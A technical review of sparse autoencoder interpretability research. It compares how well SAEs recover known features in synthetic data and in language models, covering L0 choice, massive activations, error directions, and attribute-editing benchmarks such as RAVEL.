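Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones, as the variance formula predicts. With this spread of frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the total variance, so an SAE can miss all the others and still reconstruct fairly well. The experiment tests only the effect of frequency. It can't show whether SAEs also neglect weak features, because every feature's strength comes from the same distribution.

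The other version is harder to reconcile with the mismatch claim. All features were equally frequent, so minimising squared error did not favour learning one over another. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, while the top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. Both methods minimise squared error with no sparsity penalty, and both had the same target L0. The main difference is that top-k limits the number of active latents for each activation, while BatchTopK limits the total across a batch, so squared error alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit gives training less freedom to find alternative dictionaries.

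Crowding probably adds to the difficulty. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, so twenty active features add noise of roughly 0.5 to the reading of any other feature. An active feature has a reading of about 1, so dozens of the 3,180 inactive features would look as active as an active one. We don't know whether features in language models are this crowded, and top-k's success on synthetic data doesn't seem to carry over to those models. On Gemma-2-2B, top-k SAEs with random, frozen parts were competitive with a fully trained one on standard tests, including causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that top-k did well on synthetic data because the set-up was simple.

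*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the data more like language, with 16,384 correlated features of uneven frequency in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only with its parent, and siblings can't be active together, like features for France and Germany. Frequency matters here too, since SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

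Matryoshka SAEs recovered the benchmark's features best, despite reconstructing poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from what is left to reconstruct, reconstructed well but recovered the features poorly, because it lowered the error by fitting the interference between overlapping features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same data and got a different ranking. At an L0 of 20, top-k came first on both reconstruction and recovery. It explained 90% of the variance, and the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64. Matryoshka came last on both, with 77% and 0.31. The two studies differ in how they measure recovery and in some training settings. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee good recovery, but the two don't always conflict, and training details can affect whether they do.

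Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when activations really are sums of a few directions is unlikely to work on a language model. That's reasonable, but SAEs may fail on language models for a different reason, since a model's activations may include variables that aren't single directions.

### When L0 is wrong

A poor sparsity setting can produce the same failures. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, and that this makes them mix correlated features.

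An example adapted from their proof shows the incentive. Suppose the activation is $f_1$ on 40% of inputs, $f_1 + f_2$ on another 40%, and zero on the rest, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time.

| Dictionary | Squared error on $f_1$ | Squared error on $f_1 + f_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
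| Mixed: $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed dictionary has lower squared error than the true dictionary only because the SAE can't use both latents at once. If it could, the true dictionary would also have zero error.

Their experiments support this. In one, they used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many latents stayed correct. When they raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, the SAE kept many wrong latents, but when they lowered it from 20 to 11, the SAE still learned the right ones.

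How the latents mix features depends on how the features are correlated. In a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average, an SAE that started at the true dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8 moved away from it during training. Four of the latents took on a positive amount of the fifth feature if it tended to be active alongside their own features, and a negative amount if it tended to be absent. When the features were uncorrelated, these latents did not take on any of the fifth feature.

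Setting L0 too low would be a particular problem for cities, because Japan always occurs with Asia and never with Europe. A Japan latent should then contain some of the Asia direction and a negative amount of the Europe direction. Swapping it into the Paris activation would lower Isolation, which, according to the mismatch claim, is a symptom of the objective.

In these experiments, mixing features reduced squared error only when the L0 limit was too tight, and correcting the limit removed the problem with the loss unchanged. A wrong L0 is therefore an alternative explanation to the mismatch claim. Raising L0 alone should improve Isolation if L0 is the cause, but if the cause is the loss, a different loss should help at the same L0.

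The correct L0 of a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the latents' directions overlap, since in synthetic data the overlap is smallest at the true L0. In SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, because in one Gemma layer the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0. Predicting a label from latents is also a different task from changing the model's answer by swapping them.

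Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE failed to recover the true features even though it had the correct L0 and the features were uncorrelated. Crowding may explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got a different result, since their 50 features can all be perpendicular in 100 dimensions, but 3,200 features can't. An SAE can also fail because it is too narrow. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50 features, the SAE mixed features even at its best L0, as feature hedging predicts.

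### Matching directions that never fire

A latent can point in the right direction and still not fire when its feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to restore them. Each feature is active 5% of the time, and the training loss gives some features more weight than others. The network dropped the 10 features with the least weight and represented the other 22. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's 8-dimensional activations, and counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was at least 0.90.

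| Top-k limit | Squared error | Represented features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

Reconstruction error dropped by a factor of 34 while recovery of the true features fell sharply. But this is weak evidence against squared error, because the larger limits on active latents are far too loose. An average input has only 1.6 active features, and eight suitable latents can reconstruct any activation of eight numbers, so a limit of 13 hardly constrains the dictionary.

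In the ablation test, Bal presented each represented feature alone and set its best-matching latent to zero. Bal then divided the drop in the network's output for that feature by the average change in its other outputs. The median ratio was 169 at a limit of 4. At a limit of 13 it was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature. Bal calls such latents causally inert.

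Bal's abstract overstates the result by describing these 17 as 77% of the features that pass the recovery threshold. They are 17 of all 22 best matches, including poor ones, and Bal identifies only one that passed, with a similarity of 0.92. In a rerun with stricter control of the numerical settings, the share among recovered features was 3 of 18 at a limit of 13 and 2 of 22 at a limit of 4. The counts aren't stable, since the first runs at a limit of 13 recovered only about 11% of the features and the rerun recovered 18 of 22.

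Bal traces inert latents to two causes. One is that the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, are almost exactly opposite. The network can do this because they are rarely active together. If the comparison ignores sign, one latent matches both features. But latents can't be negative, so this one always fires for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Forcing it to a negative value does raise the network's output for feature 8, so the direction itself has a causal effect.

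The other cause is top-k competition, in which a latent with roughly the right direction is repeatedly excluded from the top k because other latents activate more strongly. Bal attributes most of the original 17 to competition. In the rerun, however, opposed pairs account for all five inert latents, and the one competitive case was a borderline match that appeared on Windows but not on Linux.

The opposed pairs may reflect the matching more than the dictionary. At a limit of 4, only the matches for features 5 and 8 were inert. Leaving out a feature adds its variance to the squared error, about 0.016 here if its direction has unit length, so losing both would bring the error to at least 0.03. The error averaged only 0.011 in the first runs at that limit, so other latents probably reconstruct these features. A comparison that took sign into account might have found those latents. A learned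 mask is less prone to this problem because it selects latents by their effect on the output.

### Latents that track grammar without controlling it

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with each operator before its operands, and a simple fragment of English. This earlier design was looser because they knew the grammar that generated the text, but not how the transformers represented it.

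Top-k SAEs trained on the output of the first of the model's two layers had latents that matched the grammar. One fired only on adjectives, and another fired only when exactly one more expression would complete an arithmetic sequence. Menon and colleagues then held each latent at a series of fixed values while the model generated text. Changing the adjective latent had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech. Holding the arithmetic latent at its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression, but the model still wrote four when the sequence needed four.

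This could mean that the dictionary missed the variables, or that the model had no such variables to find. A change to the training loss helps to separate these possibilities. The extra term pairs each token with the token in the same sequence whose latents are most similar, $z_1$ with $z_2$, and blends them in a random proportion $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\lVert\, g\big(t z_1 + (1-t) z_2\big) - \big[\,t\,g(z_1) + (1-t)\,g(z_2)\big] \big\rVert_2^2$$

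Here $g$ is the decoder followed by the rest of the model. The loss penalizes the SAE when the output for the blended latents differs from the same blend of the two outputs. Related tokens thus provide weak supervision without labels.

With this term, raising the adjective latent made nouns more likely to come next, as expected in a grammar where only nouns can follow adjectives. Latents for verbs and adverbs also had predictable effects. The activations therefore contained directions that could control the next part of speech, but the ordinary loss hadn't produced latents for them. This is the most direct support for the mismatch claim among the synthetic results. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the intervention had a visible effect, so some of that control may come from pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.

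The extra term didn't help with brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues point out that it is zero whenever the output is a linear function of the latents, so it biases training towards latents with nearly linear effects. In their English grammar, what may follow an adjective, a verb or an adverb doesn't depend on where the word appears, so the model can predict it with little use of context. Brackets and arithmetic require counting across tokens, which the model does through attention, a strongly nonlinear operation. Training with the new loss still produced no causal latent for the arithmetic counter, although the model can hardly write valid expressions without such a counter.

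## What dictionaries trained on language models capture and miss

Researchers have no known features to check latents against in a trained language model, but they can measure which directions hold the variance, how many latents an SAE uses for them, and how its errors affect the model's predictions. These measurements mostly test the first part of the mismatch claim, that squared error favours high-variance directions over those the model needs. There is less evidence for the second part, that dictionaries hold latents for whole entities.

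### When one direction holds most of the variance

In many language models a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, especially the first token of a text. These massive activations attract attention from other tokens and depend little on what the text is about. They also put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models and measured the error along PC1 separately from the error outside it. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance and $U$ is the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, then

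$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{outside}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly, so nearly all their error is in the other principal components. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance. An SAE that misses 33% of the remaining 0.11% misses only 0.04% of the total, so it still explains 99.96% of the variance.

To find out how much PC1 degrades the rest of the dictionary, Delisle and Tan subtracted it from every activation before training and added it back to the SAE's output. They call this a bypass. The last two columns below show how much the bypass reduced the error outside PC1 and how much it reduced the damage to the model, measured as the rise in prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation.

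| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Cut in error outside PC1 | Cut in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
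| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The 44% cut in damage is specific to Qwen. In the other eight models where damage was measured, it fell by 0.6% to 10.6%. The error outside PC1 also doesn't closely follow PC1's share of the variance. GPT-2's SAEs miss less of the remaining variance than Gemma's do, although PC1 is far more dominant in GPT-2. So in most of these models, a dominant direction hides an error that would exist without it.

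Qwen may be different because many of its active latents point at least slightly along PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more) even on ordinary tokens, those without massive activations. On tokens with massive activations, which are only 1 to 3% of tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents did so in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On ordinary tokens the number was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen. This is the most direct evidence that a real dictionary uses its capacity the way the mismatch claim describes. But even in Qwen, two thirds of the improvement from the bypass came from the tokens with massive activations. On ordinary tokens, the bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 15% in Qwen, compared with 2% in GPT-2 and 1% in Pythia-1.4B. A city's name in the middle of a sentence is normally an ordinary token, so massive activations probably do little to limit what most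 SAEs can represent about cities.

Later layers also depend on PC1, whereas they ignored the strong direction in the earlier worked example. Setting PC1 to its average value raised Qwen's loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats per token. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B depend on PC1 too, but replacing its value with its average at the same position in the text did almost no harm, so they use little information from it beyond the token's position.

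Squared error favors directions with high variance, but an SAE trained on it still differs from principal component analysis. When each used 64 numbers per token to describe the variance outside PC1 in Gemma-2-2B, the leading principal components left 52% of it unexplained and the SAE left 21%. An SAE can use different directions on different tokens, so it can include directions that matter on only a few of them.

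A stronger test would rescale every direction to the same variance before training, so that high-variance directions no longer dominated the squared error. Delisle and Tan tried a softened form of this, called whitening, which adds a constant to each direction's variance before rescaling. In Qwen the constant was about 300 times the average variance of a direction outside PC1, so whitening mainly shrank PC1 and worked about as well as the bypass. In Gemma-2-2B the constant was close to that average, so whitening partly evened out the other directions too, but it changed the error outside PC1 and the model's loss by no more than about 1% each. This is modest evidence against the first part of the mismatch claim, at least in Gemma.

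### Latents that a ranking hides

A dominant direction might still keep a particular variable out of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan looked for an example in subject–verb agreement. They ranked latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, chose five of the top 50, and copied those five latents' values from one version of a sentence to the other. An edit succeeded if it switched the verb from "is" to "are" when the subject had changed from singular to plural, and left the verb alone when only another noun had changed.

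With the ordinary SAEs, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. The natural conclusion would be that the dictionaries lacked a latent for grammatical number. Then Delisle and Tan left latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking and chose again from the same dictionaries:

| Model | Original ranking | Same dictionary, PC1 latents left out | Retrained with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
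| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The dictionaries already contained latents that affect the verb, and retraining added little. In this case, variance dominated the loss, but the variable was still in the dictionary. A learned mask over all the latents might have found the useful ones.

The success rates are still low outside Gemma. Doubling the size of the change to the re-ranked latents raised them to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen. The five latents therefore push the verb in the right direction but too weakly. The rest of the signal could be in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

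In a second task, the model had to predict the correct one of two names. Edits succeeded at most 12% of the time in GPT-2 and less than 4% in the seven other models, whichever ranking or SAE was used. PC1 can't be the main obstacle in this task. Latents for names may not be among the 50 whose deletion does the most damage on ordinary text.

The bypass also made little difference to classification. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for four tasks covering sentiment, emotion and news topics. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

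### Different latents from run to run

The ranking was misleading because of how top-k SAEs reconstruct PC1. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the most damaging deletions had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. For 50 latents chosen at random, the figure was about 27. Let $v$ be PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. Two latents can reconstruct a signal of strength $a$ along $v$ exactly:

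$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u)$$

This works for every $u$ and every angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so each training run can learn a different pair. The sideways parts cancel when both latents are active. Deleting one leaves a sideways error of length $\tfrac{a}{2}\tan\theta$, which is large when $a$ is a massive activation. The latent then seems important even though $u$ was arbitrary. In four models, deleting only the sideways parts of the top latents caused 88 to 100% as much damage as deleting the entire latents.

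An L1 penalty removes this freedom because the two strengths add up to $a/\cos\theta$, whereas the strength of a single latent along $v$ is only $a$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to GPT-2's top-k SAEs, the share of top latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. The stable and unstable dictionaries had nearly the same squared error, so reconstruction quality couldn't reveal the instability. But the penalty fixed it by changing the sparsity term, without replacing squared error.

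Short training may add to the instability. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) tracked SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Their reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but dictionaries from different random starts kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while directions from different runs match barely better than random ones. Delisle and Tan's SAEs made about 16 passes over their data, so longer training might have helped. Short training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the L1 penalty stabilised the top latents with the same amount of training.

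### Which models and dictionaries have the problem

The most damaging latents were less reproducible than average in seven of the ten models: GPT-2, the three larger Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Llama-3.1. This was not true of Pythia-70M or either Gemma-2 model. Reproducibility also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds over 90% of the variance in the middle of the model but 11% at the last layer, where the top latents matched across runs without any bypass.

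In some models the problem comes almost entirely from the first token. Leaving that token out reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen the share stays at 99.7%.

Most of the public SAEs that Delisle and Tan checked are much less affected, partly because their makers normalised the activations or excluded extreme ones. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the fraction of variance left unexplained was typically only 2 to 5% higher outside PC1 than overall. It was about twice the overall fraction in Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection for Gemma 3, and about 100 times in Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's ratio fell to nearly 1 at most layers once Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, as its makers had done in training.

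The less affected dictionaries still miss some of the variance outside PC1. The Llama Scope SAEs left 32 to 44% of it unexplained, and Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left 13 to 30%. That unexplained variance could include information about a city's country, but massive activations would not explain well why the dictionaries missed it.

### Errors that do more harm than random ones

The effect of the missing variance depends on the direction of the error. Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 Small (cited in Engels, Smith and Tegmark, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). He replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared the effects on the model's next-token distribution. The two replacements have the same squared error, but the reconstruction moved the distribution 2.2 to 4.5 times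 as far, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads instead of the whole activation, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

The sensitivity matrix $F$ helps to interpret these ratios. For a small error $e$ in an activation with $d$ coordinates, the expected ratio is

$$\frac{e^\top F e}{\lVert e\rVert^2\;\mathrm{tr}(F)/d}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$ is the average sensitivity over all directions. Suppose the output responds equally to a tenth of the axes and not at all to the others. A random error has on average a tenth of its squared length along the sensitive axes. A ratio of 3 means that the SAE's error has 30% there, and the worst possible error would have a ratio of 10. By this standard the errors are worse than chance but well short of the worst case.

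Random directions are also a weak baseline. Most of them correspond to nothing the model represents, whereas an error made of omitted features consists of directions the model uses. Any SAE that omits real features could therefore fail Gurnee's test, even if it omits only the least important ones. Removing randomly chosen features of the same total size would be a more informative comparison. Gurnee also found no correlation between a token's frequency and the excess damage, which does not support the idea that SAEs fail mainly on what is rare, although a common token can carry a rare feature.

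Engels and colleagues could predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and more than 90% of its length, with a linear function of the original activation. An SAE that left out some directions and reconstructed the rest perfectly would produce this kind of error, because its error would be the activation's component along the omitted directions, which is a linear function of the activation.

The other half of the error, the nonlinear part, needs a different explanation. Engels and colleagues suggest that some of it is "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates. Consistent with this, they found that the nonlinear part contained fewer features the SAE had not yet learned, and that new SAEs trained on it were worse. The mismatch claim concerns omitted directions, so introduced error fits better with the rival explanation that reconstruction loses information everywhere.

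They also found that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. If the omitted directions were only rare ones that didn't fit in the smaller dictionary, extra width should fix some contexts and leave others unchanged. These results don't identify the omitted directions, so they don't establish whether variables such as a city's country are among them.

### Reconstruction as a guide to causal use

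Low squared error doesn't show that an SAE has captured anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compared SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the reconstruction scores were similar. A good score can therefore reflect structure in the text or the architecture.

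The most direct comparison of reconstruction with causal usefulness comes from a study of AION-1, which is not a language model but a transformer trained on telescope images, spectra and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a mask that marks where a survey detected an object, and moving the mask makes the model's brightness estimate collapse even when the image is unchanged. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained 15 SAEs on one layer, with different widths, sparsity levels and random starts. For each SAE, he combined the latents that responded most strongly to a correctly placed mask into one direction, added it to the activation, and measured how much of the brightness estimate this restored.

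| Direction added, all at the same length | Share of the collapse reversed |
|---|---|
| Random | 13% |
| SAE latents, range over 15 dictionaries | 26–75% |
| SAE latents, median | 52% |
| Difference between average activations | 64% |
| Principal components | 68–73% |

All 15 dictionaries did better than a random direction, but 13 did worse than the difference between two average activations. Reconstruction error didn't predict which ones did well. The SAE with the lowest error left 2.3% of variance unexplained and reversed 54% of the collapse. The SAE that reversed the most, 75%, left 6.7% unexplained. Across all 15, the correlation between error and the share of the collapse reversed is about +0.3, so SAEs with higher error did slightly better, if anything. Three SAEs with the same width and sparsity level all left 4.9% unexplained, yet they reversed 63%, 64% and 46%.

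This is good evidence that reconstruction error is a poor way to choose between dictionaries for causal work, at least for this model and task. It is weaker evidence that the dictionaries lacked the right latents, because Kendiukhov chose latents by how differently they responded to the two masks rather than by their effect on the output. A better selection might have narrowed the spread. The test also measured only whether the brightness estimate recovered, so it has no counterpart to Isolation.

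### Latents for entities and latents for attributes

If the second part of the mismatch claim is right, an SAE should have many latents that respond to a single city and few that respond to every city in a country. None of the studies discussed so far reports counts of these latents, so the evidence for this part of the claim is indirect.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues confirmed in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models, is the best of that evidence. The latent for "short" that absorbed part of "starts with S" fits the predicted pattern on a small scale, since it represents one item and carries an attribute that the item shares with others. But a word's first letter is a much simpler attribute than a city's country.

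They also describe feature splitting, in which a latent for mathematics in a small dictionary is replaced by latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Splitting is weaker evidence for entity codes, because algebra is still a category that many texts share, and a dictionary could split many latents this way without ever having one latent per city.

A useful count would start from the latents that are active on city names and record which cities activate each one. Labels alone wouldn't be enough, since a latent that fires on most French cities would look like an attribute latent even if it didn't fire on Paris because a Paris latent had absorbed its direction. The count would have to include such exceptions, compare famous cities with obscure ones, and use a layer where DAS can separate country from other attributes.

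## Attribute-editing benchmarks

Swapping latents tests the entity half of the mismatch claim more directly than measuring variance. City latents would produce low disentangle scores, but so would poorly chosen latents or a mask that swaps almost nothing. Answers to the individual questions help distinguish these explanations.

### RAVEL

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL from five types of entity:

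| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

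For Llama2-7B they kept the entities and prompts that the model handles best, which left 2,800 entities, 800 of them cities. A base prompt asks for one attribute, sometimes as a sentence and sometimes as an unfinished line of JSON. The source text either asks for an attribute of another entity or is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions it. One split of the data tests each method on entities absent from its training set, and the other tests it on new prompts about familiar entities. The disentangle scores, averaged over all five types, were:

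| Method | What determines the directions | What selects among them | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance | Classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Reconstruction and sparsity | Classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | – | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | The model's own coordinates | Results of swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Results of swaps | – | 56.5% | 57.3% |
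| Multi-task DAS | Results of swaps, including other attributes | – | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Leaving every activation unchanged would score about 50%, or slightly less because Llama2-7B gets 3 to 6% of the prompts wrong. So swapping SAE latents did no better, on average, than making no change.

Rarity can't explain much of this failure. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. Every sentence mentions a training entity, and they used only the activation at the entity's last token. If 5% of the cities are in France, a direction for France with strength 1 has a variance of 0.0475 in this data. In ordinary text, if one token in 1,000 named a city, its variance would be about 950 times smaller. Learning country directions would therefore reduce this SAE's reconstruction error far more than it would reduce a general-purpose SAE's. Country directions could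 still be too weak to learn, since the choice of sentences doesn't change their strength.

The same data increases the benefit of city latents. If 400 training cities shared the sentences equally, each would account for 1 in 400 activations. With three attributes per city, giving a city its own latent would lower the L1 penalty by about $0.0032\lambda$, which is 25 times the saving for a city that appears once in 10,000 tokens. The SAE also had enough latents to represent each city separately, with 16,384 in total, or about 40 per city.

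Selecting latents with a classifier weakens the comparison, because a latent that predicts the country may not be one that later layers use to produce it. The adversarial probe has a similar problem, since it finds the subspace whose removal most hurts a classifier. It can use any directions, yet it scored almost the same as the SAE on unseen entities. Selecting latents by what they predict instead of by their effect on the model's output may therefore account for some of the SAE's shortfall against neurons.

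### Which questions changed

The averages hide a large difference between attributes. For unseen cities, with every method applied at layer 16, Cause and Isolation were:

| Target | SAE | Neuron mask | DAS | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70 / 40 | 71 / 45 | 84 / 30 | 66 / 83 |
| Continent | 15 / 83 | 70 / 66 | 86 / 67 | 69 / 92 |
| Language | 5 / 92 | 54 / 43 | 74 / 36 | 52 / 86 |
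| Latitude | 17 / 92 | 60 / 45 | 63 / 53 | 48 / 91 |
| Longitude | 21 / 93 | 57 / 45 | 57 / 50 | 46 / 93 |
| Time zone | 14 / 91 | 54 / 72 | 74 / 71 | 62 / 93 |

City latents should give high Cause and low Isolation, but the SAE showed that pattern only for country. For the other five attributes, the swap rarely changed the target or anything else.

Low Cause could result from how Huang and colleagues chose the number of latents to swap, even if the dictionary contains these attributes. They tried several numbers for each attribute and reported the result with the best disentangle score. If no choice of latents separates an attribute from the rest, swapping very few is the safest option, because it keeps Isolation high and gives a disentangle score of about 50%.

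High Isolation is some evidence that the dictionary contains the attributes. The swapped latents go through the SAE's decoder, which rebuilds the whole activation, so the result lacks anything the dictionary omitted. Yet after a swap aimed at latitude, the model still answered 92% of questions about the other five attributes correctly for the base city, and the figure was the same after a swap aimed at language. Llama2-7B may have read some of this information from the city token before layer 16, which would keep those answers correct even if the reconstruction omitted it. But DAS could still change 57 to 86% of answers at that layer, so most of the information the model used probably passed through the reconstruction.

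The results for country support the bundling explanation better. The SAE swap changed the country 70% of the time (Cause) but left the other attributes unchanged only 40% of the time (Isolation). Multi-task DAS reached a similar Cause with an Isolation of 83%, so the layer 16 activation allows a much cleaner edit. However, the neuron mask scored almost the same as the SAE, and city latents can't explain its result because it doesn't use any.

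For some attributes, every method fails on new entities. Swapping SAE latents made the model give a Nobel laureate the source laureate's birth year 0.7% of the time, and multi-task DAS did so 2% of the time. A linear classifier predicted the birth years of unseen laureates correctly 1% of the time. Facts about other laureates don't reveal when a particular person was born, so the model may store the year only as part of that person's identity. In that case, a latent for the whole person would describe the model correctly, and a low score would not indicate a flaw in the dictionary.

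### Forty cities in GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the difference in how units were selected by training the same kind of mask over every set of units. The training labels required the target attribute to change and the other attribute to stay the same. The task was to separate country from continent in GPT-2 Small. Because this is a weak model, they gave it five worked examples before each question and kept only cities with single-token names for which it gave the correct country and continent. This left 40 cities and 1,600 ordered pairs of base and source for each target, with 20% of the pairs used for testing.

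They evaluated public SAEs, including OpenAI's, which is a top-k SAE, and one by Joseph Bloom with the standard L1 penalty. (Two SAEs trained on the model's output also scored below neurons.) At layer 1 the percentages of correct answers were:

| Units | Target country: country changes | Target country: continent stays | Target continent: continent changes | Target continent: country stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
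| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |

When the target is country, the OpenAI SAE appears to transfer the whole city, because the country changes 95% of the time and the continent stays the same only 51% of the time. When the target is continent, the country stays the same 97% of the time and the continent changes only 49% of the time. If the mask had transferred the whole city here too, the country would have changed.

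A simple calculation accounts for both results. Let $s$ be the share of test pairs in which the two cities are on the same continent. For these pairs the right continent is the same whether the mask swaps everything or nothing. If few pairs share a country, the disentangle scores for the two crudest swaps are:

| Swap | Target country | Target continent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $(1+s)/2$ | About 1/2 |
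| Nothing | About 1/2 | $(1+s)/2$ |

The best crude strategy is to swap everything when the target is country and nothing when it is continent. If $s$ is 47%, this strategy scores 73.5%. Neurons scored 71% and 72% on the two targets, and the OpenAI SAE scored 73% on both. An $s$ near 50% is plausible, since 40 cities split evenly between two continents would give 50%.

The mask sizes also seem consistent with this strategy. The neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons for country and 12% for continent. The OpenAI SAE's masks swapped about 71% and 32% of the active latents, respectively. These proportions alone don't prove that the masks are crude, because DAS swapped 76% and 21% of its rotated coordinates and still separated the attributes well. But together with the accuracies, they suggest that the neuron and OpenAI SAE masks separated the attributes little or not at all.

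A mask over city latents would produce the OpenAI SAE's 95% and 51%, but so would a mask over any units that mix country and continent too thoroughly to separate. The scores therefore aren't evidence of city latents in particular. Neurons mix the two this way, although nobody trained them to reconstruct anything sparsely. The SAE's five-point lead over neurons on keeping the continent could be chance in a test of 320 pairs. The comparison does show that the SAE did not separate country from continent, which it was supposed to do.

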